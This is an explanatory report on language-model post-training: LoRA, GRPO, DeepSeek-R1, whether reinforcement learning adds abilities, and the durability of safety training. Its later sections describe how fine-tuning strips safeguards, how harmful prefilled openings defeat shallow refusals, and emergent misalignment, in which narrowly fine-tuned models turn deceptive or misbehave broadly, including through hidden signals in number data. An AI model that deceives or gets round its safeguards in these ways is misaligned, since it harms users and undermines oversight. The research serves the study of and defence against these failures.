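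LoRA limits how much further training changes the weights. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but better preserved the base model's abilities, according to Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*. In a reinforcement learning run reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the token vectors and output layer unchanged. How far the weights move is only a rough guide to damage, because a small change in the wrong place can still do harm.

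Stopping early is the easiest precaution against forgetting. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, adding new examples kept lowering the loss, but even with more examples, training for more than about two passes through the data was not worthwhile. Their models were losing the ability to follow general instructions, which shows that forgetting affects trained behaviour as well as knowledge. A company that fine-tunes someone else's finished model can unintentionally weaken the model's safety training in the same way.

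## Reinforcement learning, and whether adaptation adds new abilities

InstructGPT's reward model could only estimate what people would like, and it probably learned their preference for cautious answers. Some tasks, such as calculations and coding problems, don't need such an estimate, because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning on tasks like these produced the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024. Their large gains intensified a wider dispute about whether adaptation gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out those it acquired in pretraining.

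### Rewards that a program can check

Developers need a large supply of tasks with reliable checks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how a public project, SWE-rebench, builds coding tasks from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The project keeps those that solve a well-described problem and come with tests, then runs each one. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, every failing test passes after it, and the fix breaks nothing else. Only 21,336 tasks meet these conditions. For work that no program can grade, such as financial analysis, AI companies pay professionals to list what a good answer should contain, so human judgment still shapes the reward.

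A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are of the group's rewards. A gradient step then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

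Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24, and only 408 is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. For simplicity, assume the model chooses among just these four answers, with one adjustable score for each, and that they start out equally likely. Training maximises the average of Aᵢ log π(answer i), where Aᵢ is the answer's advantage and π is the model's probability. The slope of this average with respect to each score is a quarter of that answer's advantage, so with a learning rate of 1, the score for 408 rises by 0.43 and the other three fall by 0.14.

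| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 428 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A real answer may be thousands of tokens long, and basic GRPO gives every token the same advantage, including any false starts in an answer that ends up right. Each step also changes the probabilities far less than in this example. GRPO limits how much a step can gain by shifting any one token's probability, and it often includes a penalty for diverging from the starting model, as preference training does.

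If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the starting model already succeeding now and then. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, but a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never get a reward to learn from.

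The main alternative to GRPO is PPO, which was used for InstructGPT. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches and limited compute, because the critic reduced the number of attempts needed by enough to offset the compute used to train it. GRPO caught up as batches grew, but it needed larger batches to do so on longer and more complex tasks.

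### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 Daya Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the method. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied GRPO to it without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and its answer in the required places. They avoided a learned reward model because they expected training to produce answers that scored well on it without being correct.

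The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. (The later version of the paper in *Nature* gives 77.9%.) Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back to check its own steps, although no one had given it examples of doing so. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

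To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added more stages. They fine-tuned the base on several thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base again on both sets. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base.

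| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where long reasoning helps most and a program can check the result. The comparison with V3 probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on some output from an earlier R1-type model. R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison because its training started from the base model.

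The base model may have learned more of this style of reasoning in pretraining than its 15.6% score suggests. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3-Base already reconsidered its work in some answers before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its web data contained answers written by other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a later model whose developers tried to keep it from learning from other models' output. They used no synthetic text in pretraining, tried to remove AI-written pages, and began reinforcement learning without showing the model any reasoning traces. The model still scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. It is therefore unlikely to have learned to reason by copying other AI models, though it may have learned from the many worked solutions in books and code written by people.

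### The case that training brings out existing abilities

Chunting Zhou and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. In 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's. The paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

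The experiment supports the claim about style much better than the claim about abilities. Most of the prompts were requests for advice, explanations or creative writing, and a pleasant, well-organised answer can win such a comparison even if the model that wrote it is no stronger. In 2024 Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI fine-tuned models for mathematics, coding and other tasks, and found that performance kept improving as a power law in the number of examples. A thousand examples were enough to change how a model answered, but not for it to reach its best performance.

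Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on reinforcement learning, by giving both the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented pair of problems shows how the ranking can reverse:

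| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made this model much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has also removed the rare approach that used to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison on AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave high probability to most of the reasoning that the trained model produced. By contrast, fine-tuning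 on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, had seen something similar to the reinforcement learning results in 2024, when its training improved majority votes but not pass@k.

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family random rewards for its answers. Its score on a test of 500 competition problems still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. They did not produce similar gains in the Llama and Olmo models the team tried. A large gain on a Qwen model alone is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning has taught it anything.

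### The case for new abilities

Pass@k can reward lucky guesses on tests like AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them, so luck can't explain the whole result. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to count only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts.

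Training may also have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the penalty for diverging from the starting model, but periodically replaced that reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that training could keep changing it. On some puzzles, including a type not in the training set, the trained model succeeded almost every time, while the original failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it already did well, pass@128 fell, as in Yue's study. The starting model was also a distilled version of R1 rather than a base model, so the experiment measures what extra reinforcement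 learning added to a model that could already reason at length.

Controlled experiments help clarify what counts as a new ability. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model improved at chains of three or more, which it had never practised. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the problems were slightly too hard for the base model. It just made success more reliable on problems the model could already solve, and achieved little on problems far beyond it.

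These results are reasonably consistent. Short runs on familiar mathematics mostly make a model find answers it could already reach, while longer runs on well-chosen problems can combine its skills in ways that it practically never would have. Both fit Pachocki's description of most methods as harnessing what pretraining provides. It is hard to draw a sharp line between reaching existing answers more often and gaining a new ability, because a language model gives some positive probability to every sequence of tokens. Suppose a solution needs 1,000 tokens in a row to be right. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time succeeds about once in 2 × 10²² attempts, so it can solve the problem in principle but not in practice. At 99.9% per token, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

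Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to the strongest models is still an open question. To test this, outsiders would need to compare those models with their base models, which companies rarely release.

### How much it has added to released models

The size of the effect is easier to establish than its nature. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article on loss and capabilities, gives AECI figures for several models. AECI is a capability index with a scale close to Epoch AI's. Losses for the OpenAI models come from the series Pachocki published.

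| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval of 145 to 149, and its *GPT-4o (May 2024)* page lists GPT-4o at 128. The gap is 19 to 22 points, depending on the version of the index, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5, whose improvement came from a larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o.

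Reinforcement learning itself accounts for only part of the gap. o3 also uses extra computation on every question to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it learned to use that computation well during training. The index relies heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Each model gets one score per benchmark, so the figures can't show whether GPT-4o's base model would have found the same answers in a thousand attempts.

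Anthropic's models show a smaller change of the same kind. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

### One base model, many releases

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 may have near-identical losses because they share a base. Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The losses are consistent with the report but don't prove it, because GPT-4, a different model, also had a loss of about 0.91. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023 and GPT-5's ends in September 2024. If GPT-5 uses GPT-4o as its base, OpenAI must have trained it further on newer text.

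The choice would have made economic sense. Earlier GPT generations suggested that GPT-5 would need a pretraining run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You estimates that a run of that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Reasoning offered comparable gains with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the total including experiments was probably higher.

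### The second stage's share of compute

At the start of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million could bring huge gains. The few later figures vary widely:

| Model | Date | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 5.5% | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
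| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | probably under 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | xAI's launch presentation |
| Olmo 3 reasoning model, 32B | November 2025 | about 9% | published GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | DeepSeek's technical report |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | about 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |

The R1 figure comes from comparing 147,000 GPU-hours for all its additional training with 2.66 million for pretraining its base model. xAI's figure for Grok 4 covers only reinforcement learning, while most of the others cover all post-training. GPU-hours also overstate additional training's share of total FLOP, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing answers one token at a time, which leaves the chips partly idle. None of these figures include experiments, which used most of Olmo 3's post-training compute.

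There is no public figure for reinforcement learning's share of training compute in the leading models of late 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is an upper limit on their total compute, with no breakdown by training stage. Reinforcement learning's share has clearly grown since 2024, and at xAI it equalled that of pretraining, but other companies may not have done the same.

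Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can't keep growing rapidly. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, it can grow a hundredfold while the total roughly doubles. Once the two are equal, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total chip supply, unless pretraining shrinks. The publication Transformer reported in 2025 that the two costs were becoming comparable, and cited Epoch researchers who expected the growth in post-training to slow within little more than a year.

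In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a one-time increase in their pace of progress when they began large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The writer questions the popular explanation that AI coding assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration. The evidence covers only two companies and the data for each are noisy, so it doesn't settle the matter.

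"Pretrain, then adapt" still describes the order correctly. Even Grok 4 was first trained to predict text, and a network with random parameters would almost never earn a reward by solving a problem. The word "adapt" is less apt for a stage that can add 20 points to a model's capability score. The stages also feed into each other. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI collects data from its post-training programmes and uses it in midtraining, so a later base model may learn from earlier models' attempts at post-training tasks.

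Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach a model how to behave. Kaplan lists being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn from it, alongside solving science problems and writing code. A single round of training meant to make a model safe may therefore also make it more capable.

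## Making models safe after pretraining: the argument and the evidence

Developers do most of their safety training after pretraining, with the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make a model useful. Rae and colleagues argued for this early and explicitly in their 2021 paper on Gopher. They thought developers could tackle some harms during pretraining, such as leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages. But they expected many others to be easier to handle downstream, meaning in the work that turns a base model into a product. That work includes fine-tuning, monitoring, staged releases and guidelines for particular uses.

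### The argument for waiting

Their first reason was that fine-tuning can correct a model's faults much sooner than pretraining can. Pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat often, so a developer who wants to correct a fault in pretraining may have to wait for the next model. Speed matters most where the right behaviour changes as facts go out of date, social values shift and researchers learn more about which remedies work. It also matters when a remedy causes harm. Developers who filter web pages for toxicity can accidentally remove text by or about marginalised groups, which makes the model worse at handling such text. If they filtered before pretraining, they are left with that mistake until they train another model.

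The GPT-3 team had already faced this problem when a bug left test material in the model's training data. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they marked or left out the doubtful results instead. The bug only made some test scores less trustworthy, but correcting it would have been just as expensive if it had let through private medical records.

Safety also depends on the application. A chatbot should not insult its users, but a translation system has to translate an insult as an insult, or it misrepresents the speaker. No single rule about toxic language suits a base model used for both.

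Even within one application, a developer may use the same base model in conflicting roles, such as writing answers and checking them. The version that writes should avoid producing toxic text, but the version that checks must detect it, and filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data can make detection worse. Fine-tuning a separate version for each role avoids the conflict. The same applies to honesty, since a developer may want both a truthful model and a good lie detector.

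Rae and colleagues caution that whether a particular harm is best handled downstream is an empirical question. Where downstream handling fails in practice, "mistakes will be locked in until the next LM is retrained". They give good reasons to think that later repairs are cheaper and more flexible, but they don't show how well those repairs hold.

### Gopher's toxicity and dialogue tests

Gopher's results fit the argument fairly well. The team had each model in the Gopher family continue about 10,000 sentence openings from web text, 25 times each. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that looks for comments rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations, and this effect was stronger in larger models, levelling off at about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every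 size and slightly below the level of the training data. Larger models therefore matched the tone of the prompt more closely, as one would expect from better predictors of text, but were not more toxic in general.

Larger models were also better at detecting toxicity when they classified online comments after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The smaller models did no better than guessing, while Gopher reached about 0.76 with 20 examples. This is far below the 0.97 that Perspective API scores on its own evaluation, and Gopher's judgments were biased against some social groups. But the two trends together support the point about recognition, because a model that has learned what toxic text looks like can both continue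 it and identify it.

A prompt was enough to stop larger models from giving more toxic answers than smaller ones to toxic questions. On its own, Gopher did not behave like a chatbot. When the team asked it "What am I thinking?", one reply was a diary entry. So they started each conversation with a text that described Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive and showed it talking to a user. With this prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly with size from 117 million parameters upwards, except on the most toxic questions. Larger models may have followed the description better. Amanda Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that prompting had the same effect on another family of models.

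Rae and colleagues also fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of conversation from the web. They gave the fine-tuned and original models the dialogue prompt and asked people to compare the answers. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred each model half the time, which surprised the team. A sample of that size could miss a difference of two or three percentage points, but it would have revealed a large benefit. The result provides little evidence about fine-tuning on better data, because the conversations were ordinary web text that nobody had written or ranked as examples of good answers. InstructGPT was trained on such examples, and people clearly preferred it to a prompted GPT-3.

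The prompt was also an unreliable safeguard. Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher to write questions meant to elicit offensive answers from a prompted version of the same model, and the answers included insults and discriminatory jokes. Sometimes the model mentioned an instruction to avoid a subject and then did not follow it.

Every model in the Gopher family was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in English associated with white Americans, and the gap did not close as the models grew. The Gopher paper includes weak performance for particular groups among the harms it assigns to pretraining.

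### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

The downstream approach works only if safety training survives the changes that other people make to a model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned both on popular datasets used to make models more helpful, for one pass each with the recommended settings. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score.

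| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting figures for one model differ because each dataset comes with its own standing instructions to the model.)

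Most answers still fell short of the top score, so the models had lost only part of their safety training. Safety consistently declined more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily worsen it.

Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, ordinary forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and caution. A dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer also trains the model to comply. Adding examples of refusals should help with both problems, but it helped only partly. Mixing 250 such examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so it seems to have levelled off well above the original 5.5%.

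A company that turns a chatbot into a school tutor would mostly test the tutoring, so it could easily miss a loss like this. People who want to remove a model's safeguards can do so by fine-tuning it, with far less effort than the developer spent adding them.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken safety training, at least in small models. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests, averaged over four tests, rose by 11.58 percentage points. The rise was 5.00 points for a version that had first learned from a teacher model with safety built into its pretraining.

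### Protection in the first few tokens

This fragility may arise because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base models. Given the text of a harmful answer, the chat and base models assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones to the rest. The chat models' refusals were also very uniform. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

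The probability of a whole answer has two factors:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of writing the opening of some harmful answer and, once the opening is written, a 0.8 probability of writing the rest. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0008. The model will look safe in almost any ordinary test, but if the opening does appear, the model is as likely to finish the answer as it was before safety training.

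Two tests showed how strongly the opening words of an answer affect whether the rest is harmful. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Neither base model had received any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal. Conversely, when the chat models' answers already contained some harmful text, the chance that the models would continue harmfully rose from near zero to more than half.

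Standard training methods do little to prevent this. People who write sample answers do not write ones that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples they had made, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. When an answer began with 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 4.5%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's usefulness. In automated comparisons with an older OpenAI model, its answers were preferred 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% before. The 40-token test closely resembles the training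 examples, however. On a different kind of attack, the success rate only halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to preference training. It reports that, averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. The difference was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

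The same reasoning suggests a way to protect a model during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (π/π₀)^βₜ)

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to the token at position t, π₀ is the probability the original chat model gave it, and βₜ sets how strongly the method resists change at that position. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made the third token ten times more probable, its weight is 2/101, or about 0.02, and further training barely changes its probability. With the same increase, the fiftieth token has a weight of 0.89 and learning continues almost as normal.

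The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks.

| Task | Llama-2: before | Ordinary | Weighted | Gemma: before | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

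The weighting protected Llama-2 well and barely reduced its performance on the tasks, except in mathematics, where its accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma barely needed protecting, even though its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, so shallowness alone can't explain how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. The method also requires control over the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can apply it, but nobody can make people who have downloaded the weights use it.

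### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that because safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when anything disturbs it. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats a model as a compression program, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. A model of limited size cannot fit all its data perfectly, so adding new data makes it fit the old data a little less well. Ji and colleagues derive a rough rule for how the loss of fit is shared out:

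|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the safety data, and |D₁| and |D₂| are their sizes. Δ is how much further the model's predictions move from a given dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, training on a small new dataset disturbs the safety training about 10,000 times as much as the pretraining. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

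The rule depends on strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, but real safety training comes last, and order matters a lot in practice. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption the researchers call the theory's main limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. First, they fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The two directions use different target texts, so some of the difference could be because one set of answers is easier to predict.

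The second test measured how quickly the effects of training wear off. Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the most positive examples scored highest at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The pattern was similar when the experiment used safe and unsafe answers instead of reviews. The researchers interpreted the fast drop as a return to pretrained behaviour, and the slower decline as a sign that the models were almost back to it. But the second round of training used negative reviews, not pretraining text, so the experiment can't show whether the models were returning to pretrained behaviour or learning the new data quickly.

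The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this held at every scale, safety training would become less durable as base models improved. But the size comparison stopped at 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some fine-tuning examples do more than others to bring back the earlier behaviour. The most harmful are those that differ most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted, and so produce the largest gradients. If so, developers could limit the damage by choosing their fine-tuning examples carefully. Ji and colleagues also suggested cleaning the pretraining data, but thought it too costly, much as the Gopher team had argued. By contrast, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, cite the work on shallow and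 elastic alignment as a reason to start safety work during pretraining.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Forgetting can explain why a model refuses less often, but not why it would start to behave badly in new ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

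Harmful training data can be hard for a person to spot. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4.1 and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

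Work in 2026 suggests that emergent misalignment is real but less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of 12 open-weight models consistently became misaligned. Both were among the DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with model size (correlation 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), covering eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, finds large differences between models but no clear link to size. Neither study has enough models to settle whether size matters.

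*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also shows why a single misalignment rate can mislead. Two models with similar rates could have quite different faults, and a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. Deception increased most consistently. All the models also became less coherent, and some became less capable, so such tests may partly measure general damage. Only one person checked the automated judgments.

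Stopping fine-tuning early is a fairly simple precaution. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. Customers who fine-tune a closed model often can't choose an intermediate version, but they can use a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

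It is harder to tell whether a model that has already become misaligned has recovered. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign models almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers made the lengths similar without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

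*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects other mixed results. In one study, three remedies in practical use reduced misbehaviour, but the remaining misbehaviour appeared in response to particular cues in the prompt, some of them harmless. Early stopping removed the problem from one model and only hid it in another. In a study of four pretraining mixes, models trained on each mix showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, including the model that had behaved best before fine-tuning.

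### How quickly developers can repair a model

The Gopher paper's claim about speed looks stronger now than it did in 2021, because AI agents can do much of the work of fixing models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to fix safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards).

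A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and leaks of personal information. The models to repair were small open-weight ones with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

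1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, and propose a training method.
2. Write up the method and submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects any that uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
3. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

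(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five tests, so they could not succeed by improving on one test alone. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

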